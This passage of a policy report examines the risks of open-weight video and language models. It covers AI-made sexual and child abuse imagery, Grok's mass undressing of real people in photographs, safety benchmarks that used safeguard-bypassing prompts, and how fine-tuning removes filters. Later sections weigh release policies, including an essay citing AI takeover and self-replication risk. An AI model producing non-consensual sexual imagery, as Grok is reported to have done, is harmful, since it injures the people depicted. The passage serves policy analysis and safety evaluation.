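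Filtering also varies in quality. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content out of all of Wan's training data, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. The company described the filtering in only one sentence and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users restored the missing ability through fine-tuning. A good filter makes such abilities harder to restore, as with the biology filters in *Deep Ignorance*.

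Developers can also try to remove the ability after training. Most methods for image generators have proved brittle, though one the study cites withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. Researchers have studied this much less in video generators.

### What the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of all ten video families and wrote to the developers. Only CogVideoX's developers replied. They said they had filtered sexual content and tested for it, but did not explain how. The table includes their reply.

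| Measure | Families whose developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | Wan 2.x, CogVideoX |
| Training the finished model to resist sexual use | None |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | Cosmos, CogVideoX |
| Testing it again after harmful fine-tuning | None |
| Releasing it in stages | None |
| Prohibiting non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

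None of the developers reported a worst-case test for this harm. They may have done more than they disclosed, and the researchers read only English-language reports, although some of the developers work in other languages.

Licence terms seem to have had little effect. Stability AI prohibited this abuse in two sections of the licence for Stable Video Diffusion, yet that model had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit. A licence can support a lawsuit against someone who breaks it, but it can't stop a person from running a private copy.

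The ten families don't show that missing safeguards explain which models people used for sexual content. The developers of Mochi 1 and SeedVR2 disclosed nothing on any of these points, yet both models had very little sexual use on Reddit. Cosmos was the only family with a published account of testing for sexual content, but its low ratios are probably due more to its purpose than to the testing, since Nvidia built it mainly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. With only ten families and so little disclosure, nobody can estimate how much any one safeguard helped.

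### Counts of abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that IWF analysts found 13 photo-realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, a rise of 26,362%.

The percentage is a poor guide because the 2024 count was so small. If the analysts had found 26 videos that year, the same total for 2025 would have been a rise of about 13,000%. The absolute increase is still serious. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year.

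The rise is much smaller when images and videos are counted together. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 8,029, only 14% more than the year before. Subtracting the 3,443 videos in a slightly later count by the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) leaves 4,586 still images. The total for 2024 must have been about 7,000, nearly all of them stills, so the number of stills fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply.

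The number of AI-made images the IWF assessed rose again in the first half of 2026, to 6,310, which was 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). These swings may partly reflect where analysts looked and what the public reported to them.

The unit of counting matters too, because one report can contain many files. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports with realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. That is equivalent to about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports of child sexual abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed that year. The true figure could be higher, because analysts may have mistaken some AI images for photographs. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that analysts used to recognise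 AI images by their overly polished look, but that this no longer worked in 2025.

Complaints from victims come closer to measuring harm. British children can use Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked online. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The monthly rate roughly doubled. Some of those fakes may have come from ordinary editing software.

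These figures don't identify which models offenders used. Kapoor and colleagues reported that earlier researchers had traced most of the AI-made abuse images they examined to Stable Diffusion. The evidence linking open models to the 2025 videos is mainly timing, and closed video generators were improving over the same period. The figures are consistent with capable open models having led to more abuse, but they can't show how much of the increase would have happened without those models.

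### Whether restraint still matters

Some people accept that the early releases did harm but see no point in restraint now. They argue that because Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already public, abusers would just use one of those if a developer filtered or withheld its next model. This applies the marginal-risk argument to a harm that has already spread.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that small obstacles deter many people even when a determined person can get round them. Their main evidence comes from studies of digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although anyone willing to search harder could still find free copies. They expect obstacles to work especially well against intimate imagery because many of the people who make it are teenagers with little technical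 skill. They also argue that early releases set norms. A model published without safeguards attracts a community that builds on it, and each later developer can cite the previous release as a precedent.

The piracy studies are good evidence for making existing material harder to find, which is mostly up to the platforms that host models. They did not test the measure in dispute, which is withholding a new product while an equivalent is freely available. The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that withholding may not help much, since many users stayed with the unfiltered version when a filtered one came out.

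The opposing argument, that one open release makes all later restraint pointless, also has a weakness. Public models aren't equivalent, and their quality and ease of use evidently matter. Stability AI published the first version of Stable Video Diffusion in November 2023, so people could download an open video generator throughout 2024. The IWF found 13 AI-made abuse videos that year, and the number rose into the thousands only after better models appeared. A developer whose model improves on the public ones therefore can't dismiss its own contribution.

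Hosting platforms can still act after a developer has lost control of the weights, because most people find modified models through a few large sites. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. The news site 404 Media called this a "major blow" to the people making such imagery. But users had organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules forbade sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

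A ban on one platform therefore moves some of the supply to another, unless the other enforces its own rules. The ban probably still reduces casual use, because the models become harder to find each time they move, but nobody seems to have measured the reduction. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched the two sites for words often associated with this abuse and found more than 29,000 models. Several of the words also have innocent meanings, so the total may include harmless models, but it gives the platforms reason to investigate.

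### Grok, a closed model

Image generators with closed weights can also be abused on a large scale. Elon Musk's company xAI keeps the weights of its image generator private and builds its chatbot, Grok, into Musk's social network, X. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes users flooding the chatbot with requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

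In a New York Times article, Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children. It used AI to help examine a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, and classed 12,995 as sexualised.

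The sample was large enough that chance could shift the total by only about 1%. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. Kamachee and colleagues cite another researcher's count, which peaked at 7,751 sexualised images an hour, while the nonprofit's total implies an average of more than 11,000 an hour. A peak can't be lower than an average, so the two must have counted different things. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reports the nonprofit's estimate of 23,000 images of children, which is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. All these figures count sexualised images, not all of which would be illegal.

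Even allowing for such doubts, the abuse was enormous in scale, and the study of video models had given little warning of it. In the study's Reddit count in November 2025, Grok's ratio of sexual to other discussion was 0.58, well below the ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion. A few weeks later, a new feature on a large social network changed how people used the chatbot.

Because xAI ran the model itself, it could respond in ways that Stability AI could not. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted the undressing of real people on 14 January. Such control helps only if the operator uses it, however, and Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people after the January changes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described continuing problems in June. In October, The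 News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the people in them had not consented. By then, Ofcom, the British media regulator, had been investigating X for nine months and was about to decide whether the company had broken the law.

Grok's images are easy to count because the chatbot posted them in public, whereas people who run open models at home leave no public record, so nobody can say whether open or closed models have produced more abuse. The Grok case supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that a closed model is safe.

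## Why text-to-video models are harder to judge than language models

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological risk, it could compare the model's answers with those of human experts, but the developer of a video generator has no such comparison. A user describes a scene or uploads a photograph, the model returns a few seconds of footage, and somebody has to decide whether it is harmful. Researchers give several reasons, some stronger than others, why these judgments are hard to turn into a release threshold.

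### No common scale

Solaiman found no standard way to compare the abilities of text, image, audio and video systems, which rules out a single cutoff for all of them. A regulator could still set a separate cutoff for video if testers could reliably rank video models, but so far testers have struggled to do so.

Miao, Zhu and colleagues, in *T2VSafetyBench*, made the first broad attempt in 2024. Their benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, covers 14 kinds of risk in four categories:

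- **Content:** pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing material.
- **Law and rights:** misuse of public figures' likenesses, discrimination, politically sensitive material, and infringement of copyright or trademarks.
- **Society:** illegal activities and misinformation.
- **Time:** harm that appears only across a sequence of frames, through an action, a transformation, or elements such as subtitles that are harmless until a viewer connects them.

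The researchers collected 5,151 prompts. They based 2,841 on existing collections, wrote 1,558 with the help of GPT-4, and produced the other 752 with known methods for bypassing safeguards. They reported results for only 689, to limit computing and because some services blocked requests. Each of nine models made one video per prompt. GPT-4o judged one frame per second of each video, and at least three volunteers watched each video in full.

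The share of videos that volunteers judged unsafe ranged from 18.9% for Open-Sora-Plan to 61.9% for Open-Sora. Both are open models, and neither had a way to detect sexual content. Miao and colleagues attribute Open-Sora-Plan's low share partly to its limited ability. Many of the celebrities in its videos were unrecognisable, and it couldn't draw a clear trademark. A low share of unsafe videos can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it is bad at making videos, and a bad model may improve once other people fine-tune it.

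*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) partly distinguished caution from limited ability by counting refusals and harmful videos separately. The four open models it tested accepted every harmful request, but only 24% to 36% of the requests led to a harmful video. Of the three closed models, Amazon's Nova Reel had a rate of 10%, the lowest of all seven models, and Pika had the highest, at 40%. Most of the models produced fewer harmful videos when the wording of a request hid its purpose. The researchers thought this showed limited ability rather than caution, since the models often failed to make what the prompt implied.

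Two benchmarks go beyond text prompts. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs text with a starting image, each chosen to look harmless alone, such as a photograph of two rival presidential candidates and an instruction to make them hug. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests models that produce sound as well as pictures, using every combination of two or more kinds of input.

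| Benchmark | Input | Size of the test | Models | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, 2024 | Text | 689 prompts | 9 | 18.9% to 61.9% of videos unsafe |
| Potter and colleagues, 2025 | Text | 780 prompts | 7 | 10% to 40% of prompts led to harmful video |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Text and a starting image | 392 pairs | 5 | Average unsafety score of 17.1 to 44.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Two or more of text, image, audio and video | 11,024 requests | 4 | 34.0% to 91.7% of requests produced the intended harm |

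These ranges have no common unit, and the models' ranking can also change from one benchmark to another. In the 2024 test, Runway's Gen-3 made more unsafe videos than Kuaishou's Kling, 37.9% against 27.2%. In *SafeGen-Bench*, a faster version of Gen-3 scored safer than Kling, 17.1 against 24.7. The versions, prompts and scoring all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a regulator's choice between these tests would determine which company looked safer.

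A single model's score can vary just as much within one benchmark. Jiang and colleagues got harmful output from the closed model Seedance 2.0 in 5.5% of requests that combined an image, audio and video, and in 65.9% of those that combined text, audio and video. The overall rate of 34% therefore depends on how many requests of each type they included.

Tests of language models in biology and hacking are easier to interpret, because a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a model either finds the hidden text in a hacking challenge or doesn't. A video benchmark's score depends both on what the model can depict and on what the service around it refuses to depict. Comparing the model with a human expert would also tell testers little, because a skilled editor with enough time could already fake most of these scenes. Kamachee and colleagues describe how much time and experience it took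 to make such fakes in Photoshop before 2022. The important change is that an amateur can now make them quickly and cheaply. Testers could measure this change by timing amateurs and professionals on the same harmless task, but none of the four benchmarks does so.

Language models are easier to judge than text-to-video models only for harms that depend on expert knowledge or skill. They also write harassment and propaganda, which are about as hard to score as a video.

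### Realism is useful and harmful

Film-makers and blackmailers both want video with convincing faces, movement and light. *SafeGen-Bench* found that the open model CogVideoX had the highest average scores for both quality and unsafety, while Gen-3 had the lowest for both. Across the five models tested, the correlation between the two averages is about 0.78. Five models are too few to establish much, and the commercial ones had filters that rejected some requests, but the pattern is what one would expect if danger and usefulness came from the same ability. A developer could easily measure realism, but a release cutoff based on it would block the best models for everybody.

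Hacking skills serve both attackers and defenders, but testers can set a task that few people have an innocent reason to do, such as taking over a company's whole network. They often can't set such a task for deceptive video, because the same footage can be harmless or dangerous depending on how it is presented. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a safety report on the company's first public video generator, gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate film-making until somebody presents it as news.

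The argument is weaker for sexual imagery. A model can produce a convincing street or kitchen without having learned to depict sex, so a tester can check for that ability separately. The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that developers can at least make the ability less useful.

Testing whether a model can produce likenesses of particular people is harder because users can add that ability after the weights are published. In September 2022, a month after the release of Stable Diffusion, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach an image model what a person looked like from three to five photographs. Kamachee and colleagues think such tools extended the abuse from celebrities to anyone with a few pictures online. A developer who checks only that a model can't depict famous people by name has therefore tested only a small part of the risk. A worst-case test would have to include fine-tuning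 the model on photographs of a volunteer.

### Consent does not show in the picture

A clip of a woman in a swimsuit may be an advertisement she was paid for, while an identical clip may be harassment. Solaiman warned in 2023 that technical filters might be unable to tell consensual from non-consensual content, or even sexual content from other nudity.

Research on Grok shows how this affects measurement. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which the chatbot had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. That count was more than 70% higher than the estimate made after adding human annotation, which was about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations.

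Even the lower figure is based on users' requests and Grok's outputs, without accounting for whether the people depicted had consented. About 23% of them were private individuals, but the targets also included adult content creators, some of whom may have welcomed or requested the images. Many requests were for small changes to an ordinary photograph. About 60% asked for more revealing clothes and 5% asked for swimwear, though some requests fell into more than one category. Such an image breaks no obvious rule about content, and the harm comes from making it without the person's consent.

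A company that hosts a video model can at least ask users about consent. In Sora 2, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, real people could appear only if they had opted in, and they could later withdraw permission. OpenAI afterwards let users animate photographs of friends and family if they first declared that everyone shown had consented, according to its *Creating with Sora safely*. OpenAI could not tell from the photograph whether the declaration was true.

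Consent is a bigger obstacle to counting harm after release than to testing a model beforehand. With the help of consenting adults, a developer can test whether the model can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual video of the person in it, without knowing which future users will have permission. If it can, some people will use it on others who have not consented.

### Time and sound

Automated checks often look at a few still frames, but a video can be harmful in ways that no single frame shows. For example, rapid flashing can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Potter and colleagues included this risk in their benchmark because a still image can't reveal it. However, their AI judge was given only ten frames from each video, too few to establish how fast anything flashes.

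In the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the volunteers least about harm that came from connecting separate elements of a video, with a correlation of 0.627, compared with 0.896 for misuse of public figures. GPT-4o also flagged videos in this group that the volunteers considered safe. It judged 43.1% of Pika's videos unsafe, while the volunteers judged 18.1% unsafe. A developer relying on GPT-4o might have withheld a model that the volunteers considered much less dangerous.

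Sound adds another way for harmless parts of a video to become harmful in combination. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that Sora 2 scanned transcripts of its generated speech and blocked attempts to imitate living musicians. A transcript doesn't show whose voice is speaking, and a harmless sentence can become a threat or an insult when paired with a particular picture.

Jiang and colleagues used three AI judges, which were unanimous on only 62.29% of the videos. People who checked the results found that the judges had missed harm that depended on sound and picture together. The researchers therefore had three trained experts assess all 32,592 videos, and the experts were unanimous on 96.26%. So people can judge these videos reliably, at least for visible harms such as violence and sexual content. Human review is expensive for a service that has to check every video before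 a user sees it, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs it only once per model.

### Effects on trust and evidence

Convincing fake footage can mislead viewers, and it gives anyone caught on a real recording an excuse to call that recording fake. These effects build up across many videos from many models, so they may be hard to trace to a particular system, as Solaiman warned. Text generators have the same problem to some extent, but few people have treated an anonymous paragraph as proof that something happened.

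The frameworks companies use to judge severe risks offer little help with text-to-video models. In December 2024, OpenAI assessed Sora under its Preparedness Framework, which then covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had no evidence of significant risk except in persuasion, where it saw potential for impersonation, misinformation and scams. By the time OpenAI tested gpt-oss the following year, the framework no longer tracked persuasion, so a video generator could pass easily however convincing its fakes were.

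OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora even if somebody had removed the visible watermark, but nobody can reliably trace videos that people make on their own computers. A developer could therefore compare its model with the best public ones to assess whether releasing it would make convincing, untraceable footage noticeably easier to produce. This comparison wouldn't measure public trust, but it would be easier to make and would identify the releases most likely to affect that trust.

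### What remains of Sora's safeguards

OpenAI has never published Sora's weights, but its documents describe in detail how a company protects a hosted video model. The comparison below also draws on OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). The last column shows what would happen to each safeguard if the weights were public.

| Safeguard | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 | With public weights |
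|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters removed the most explicit, violent and otherwise sensitive material | Filters removed harmful material | Remains, though fine-tuning may restore the missing ability |
| Requests | Classifiers and lists of banned words checked prompts and uploads | Classifiers checked prompts | Lost |
| Finished videos | Classifiers checked one or two frames per second, depending on the harm | Classifiers and a reasoning model checked frames, descriptions and speech | Lost |
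| Real people | Only some users could upload pictures of people | Only people who had opted in could appear | Lost |
| Marks of origin | Hidden metadata, and a watermark that paying users could leave off | Hidden metadata and a moving watermark | Users can leave both off |
| Accounts | Adults only, with penalties for misuse | Limits for teenagers, parental controls and penalties | Lost |

Only the filtering of training data affects the weights. The other safeguards are software or company policies that apply because every request passes through OpenAI's servers. A developer could supply similar software with an open model, but users could remove it.

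Published safety scores can mislead because they may measure a model's filters rather than the model itself. To test Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model that tried to comply with everything, and measured how many of the unsafe videos its filters would have stopped. The results ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. An open release would leave out the filters, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model produced unsafe videos without them.

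In the 2024 benchmark, Stable Video Diffusion produced no pornographic videos, and Miao and colleagues called it nearly impeccable on sexual content. They credited a detector that checked each finished video. But when Kamachee and colleagues searched sexual Reddit forums, Stable Video Diffusion was the open-weight model that came up most often. Testing the model with the detector on was probably a poor guide to what people would do with it at home.

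OpenAI also kept the ability to end the service. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

### The test that may be a crime

Developers are least free to test text-to-video models for their most serious misuse, the production of child sexual abuse material. A worst-case test would mean fine-tuning a model to produce this material and counting how often it succeeded, but in the UK it is a crime to make or possess it, including when AI generates it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as legally blocked from testing a model's ability to produce it, or at serious legal risk if they try, so developers can't find out when their safeguards fail. The same applies to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

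Biologists get round a similar problem by testing models on harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills. As lawful substitutes, developers of video models can test for sexual content involving adults and test their filters on ordinary photographs. OpenAI tested Sora's age classifier on nearly 5,000 images, and it failed to recognise 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children. But a user with the weights could remove such a filter, and a model's ability to produce sexual content involving adults is only indirect evidence that it can produce such content involving children.

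Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, addresses both offenders and people who test models. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders and will not criminalise AI developers. Even so, a developer running a full worst-case test would have to build something very like the model the offence describes.

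The Act therefore lets a minister authorise organisations to carry out such tests. Under the plan the government described in November 2025, an authorisation could come with conditions and fees, the minister could suspend or withdraw it, and a tester who broke the conditions could be fined. Before anyone can be authorised, the minister has to make regulations, and Parliament has to approve them in draft. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces, reports that only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June.

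Authorised testing would fill a gap, but it would have limits that other safety tests don't. Outside researchers would need their own authorisation to repeat a test, so most people would have to take the result on trust. A British authorisation also wouldn't protect a developer that ran the test in another country.

### Audio and interactive worlds

Most of these difficulties also apply to models that generate speech. A cloned voice is both useful and dangerous because it sounds like a real person, and a recording doesn't show whether that person agreed to the cloning. World models, which generate a scene that a user can move around in and change, are harder still to test. What appears depends on what the user does, so there is no finished video to check. Testers can only sample a few of the possible paths, and a harmful scene may appear only after many harmless steps.

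### Why a video threshold might be easier to set

There is a good case that video models are easier to judge than this section has suggested so far. No language model is known to have helped cause a pandemic, so a threshold for biological risk depends on estimates of a rare event. Abusive AI-generated video is common, and investigators such as the IWF already count it. Developers know what the abuse looks like and roughly what training data makes it easier.

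Kamachee and colleagues come close to stating a rule. They argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual content, fails to add adequate safeguards after training, and then publishes the weights. An inspector could apply such a rule by checking the training data and trying to undo the safeguards, without having to predict how many people will misuse the model or estimate the harm to each victim.

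The difficulty is the word "effectively", since Wan became popular for sexual video despite Alibaba's reported filtering. Filtering may also give less protection here than in biology, because pornography for retraining a model is much easier to find than specialist scientific material. A threshold would therefore have to depend on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability, measured on adult content, and on whether the fine-tuned model is better or easier to use than what people can already download. Developers could run that test today, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report of one for any of the ten model families they reviewed.

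A rule of this kind would cover sexual imagery and perhaps some graphic violence, but not a fake video of police firing on a crowd. To prevent a model from generating that video by filtering its training data, a developer would have to remove streets, crowds and uniforms, which would make the model useless to most film-makers.

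## Weighing the benefits and deciding who must prove what

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release needs to know its benefits, even if the harm can be estimated precisely. Suppose everyone agreed that a model would cause $10 million of damage a year. That would be a good reason to block its release if it offered nothing new, but not if it helped doctors save thousands of lives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

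The comparison with existing models applies to benefits as well as risks. A developer may argue that its release adds almost no risk because similar models are already public, but if so, the release probably adds little benefit either.

### What openness is worth

Tse and colleagues sort the benefits into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power. They add that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should publish any particular model.

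The best evidence of benefits concerns research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed access to the weights. About 67% of these fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internal workings, which is how researchers study why a model behaves as it does. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers almost always just sent prompts and studied the answers. The study identified eight ways of using a model, of which five required the weights and two mostly required them.

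The study shows what weights make possible, but not how much research would be lost without them, because it selected papers that needed them. Companies could also give researchers much deeper access to closed models, though they have commercial reasons not to.

Dunivin (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% used at least one open-weight family. Many of these researchers may only have sent prompts, so the figures are better evidence that open models are popular than that the research depended on them.

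Estimates of the economic benefit are rougher. MIT Sloan reports that users could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever that made sense, before counting the cost of switching. Much of that money now goes to AI companies, so the saving to users is larger than the gain to society. The saving also comes from models that are already public, and the next release might add very little to it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open models, so they use estimates for open-source software instead.

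Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, or a team adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models without safeguards on Hugging Face. That is a small fraction of the total, so most modified versions probably have other purposes.

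The value of openness for defence is disputed. In July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

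Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that customers would use with free models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei's point about biology still seems right, so evidence from software security can't show that openness generally helps defenders.

A less concentrated industry is the hardest benefit to value. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubt in *Open-Access AI* that open weights do as much for democratisation, innovation and accountability as their advocates claim. Dunivin's figures partly support that doubt, because Qwen alone accounted for half of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family. But researchers who depend on Qwen can keep a working copy whatever Alibaba does, while users of a hosted model can suddenly lose access.

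### Publish unless the danger is clear

The article in AI Frontiers, dated 31 August 2025, argues that developers should be free to publish powerful models by default. It relies on three premises:

1. The evidence that open models greatly increase the risk of catastrophe is weak, and experts disagree about it.
2. Other people can reduce the harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.
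3. Restrictions have costs of their own. Businesses and researchers would depend on a few companies for a technology that they could neither inspect nor adapt, which the article calls "digital feudalism".

The article concludes that a regulator should restrict an open model only when evidence makes it confident that the model poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can deal with. It would still allow regulators to require developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside evaluations and document their reasons for release.

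American policy has followed similar reasoning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that the NTIA, a US agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act later. The 2026 industry letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a more permissive standard if it means waiting until somebody has been hurt.

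The article's first premise, that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, is hard to defend for hacking after the results of 2026. Demanding confident evidence of danger also rewards developers for not testing for it. Most developers of open-weight models have never reported a worst-case test, so they have produced little evidence that anyone could use against them. The outside evaluations that the article would accept could fix this, but only if they were compulsory and included modified copies of the model.

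### Withhold until safety is shown

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights or stop people from removing their safeguards. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety. Since nobody systematically tracks dangerous abilities in open models, society might discover only after release that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. They conclude that a developer should not publish a model unless there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed.

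They think open release may remain appropriate for most models, and they don't ask developers to withdraw existing ones. For the most capable models, they suggest letting approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data, or letting researchers experiment in a closed environment. But they accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access.

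Approved access would preserve much of the research benefit, but little of the private use or price competition. It can also fail, as it did when the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked before Stability AI released them publicly.

A larger difficulty is deciding what evidence would show that a model is safe. No worst-case test can rule out danger, so anyone who holds this position needs to state a margin for error. Choosing that margin means deciding how much benefit to give up for how much protection.

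### Accept some deaths to reduce a larger risk

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a third view in his essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (9 June 2025). Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could help amateurs make biological weapons.

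He estimated an average of about 100,000 additional deaths a year, with great uncertainty. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He put the increase in that chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. The estimate also assumes that closed models have good safeguards, so it would be too high if attackers could get the same help from closed models.

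At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were that large. The estimate of $25 billion in savings for users is well below that range, though it leaves out the benefits to research and privacy.

He nevertheless thought that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the larger danger from AI. He put the chance that AI systems would eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes. Open models could help by letting researchers outside the AI companies work on safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

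This argument depends heavily on the size of the later danger. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases expected to cause 100,000 deaths would prevent as many as it caused if it reduced the later toll by just one part in 16,000. But nobody could measure an effect that small, or even tell whether it was a reduction. Open models might also help outsiders build more powerful AI, as Greenblatt acknowledges, or give more governments and groups nearly the best systems, as a commenter on the essay objected. If the net effect were to increase the later toll by one part in 16,000, the releases would cause twice as many deaths as originally estimated.

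Another commenter questioned the research benefit because they found little sign that safety researchers used the full-size DeepSeek models. Researchers mostly used much smaller ones. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones. Miller and colleagues' sample is consistent with both accounts, since most of its models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. If small models are enough for most safety research, developers could publish those and withhold the largest, which would keep much of the benefit at a lower risk.

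Greenblatt thought that people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against release at that level of ability, but he did not campaign for it either, describing it as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to press for better checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

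He thought the balance would probably reverse once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about 50%, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons. Open models have improved a great deal since June 2025, so his conclusion can't be applied to the models of late 2026 without checking them against these limits.

### One model, three verdicts

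Suppose a developer's new model has narrowly passed a worst-case test. Expert estimates of the chance that it would help amateurs make biological weapons range from 1% to 20%. If it does help them, releasing the weights would cause an average of $100 billion of harm a year, the low end of Greenblatt's range. Either way, the release would bring $5 billion a year in ordinary benefits. All these figures except the $100 billion are invented.

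If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing it does more good than harm on average when

p × $100 billion < $5 billion

which means that p must be below 5%. The experts' range includes values on both sides of that line.

| Position | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish unless the danger is clear | Nobody has shown that p is above 5% | Publish |
| Withhold until safety is shown | Nobody has shown that p is below 5% | Withhold, or admit approved researchers only |
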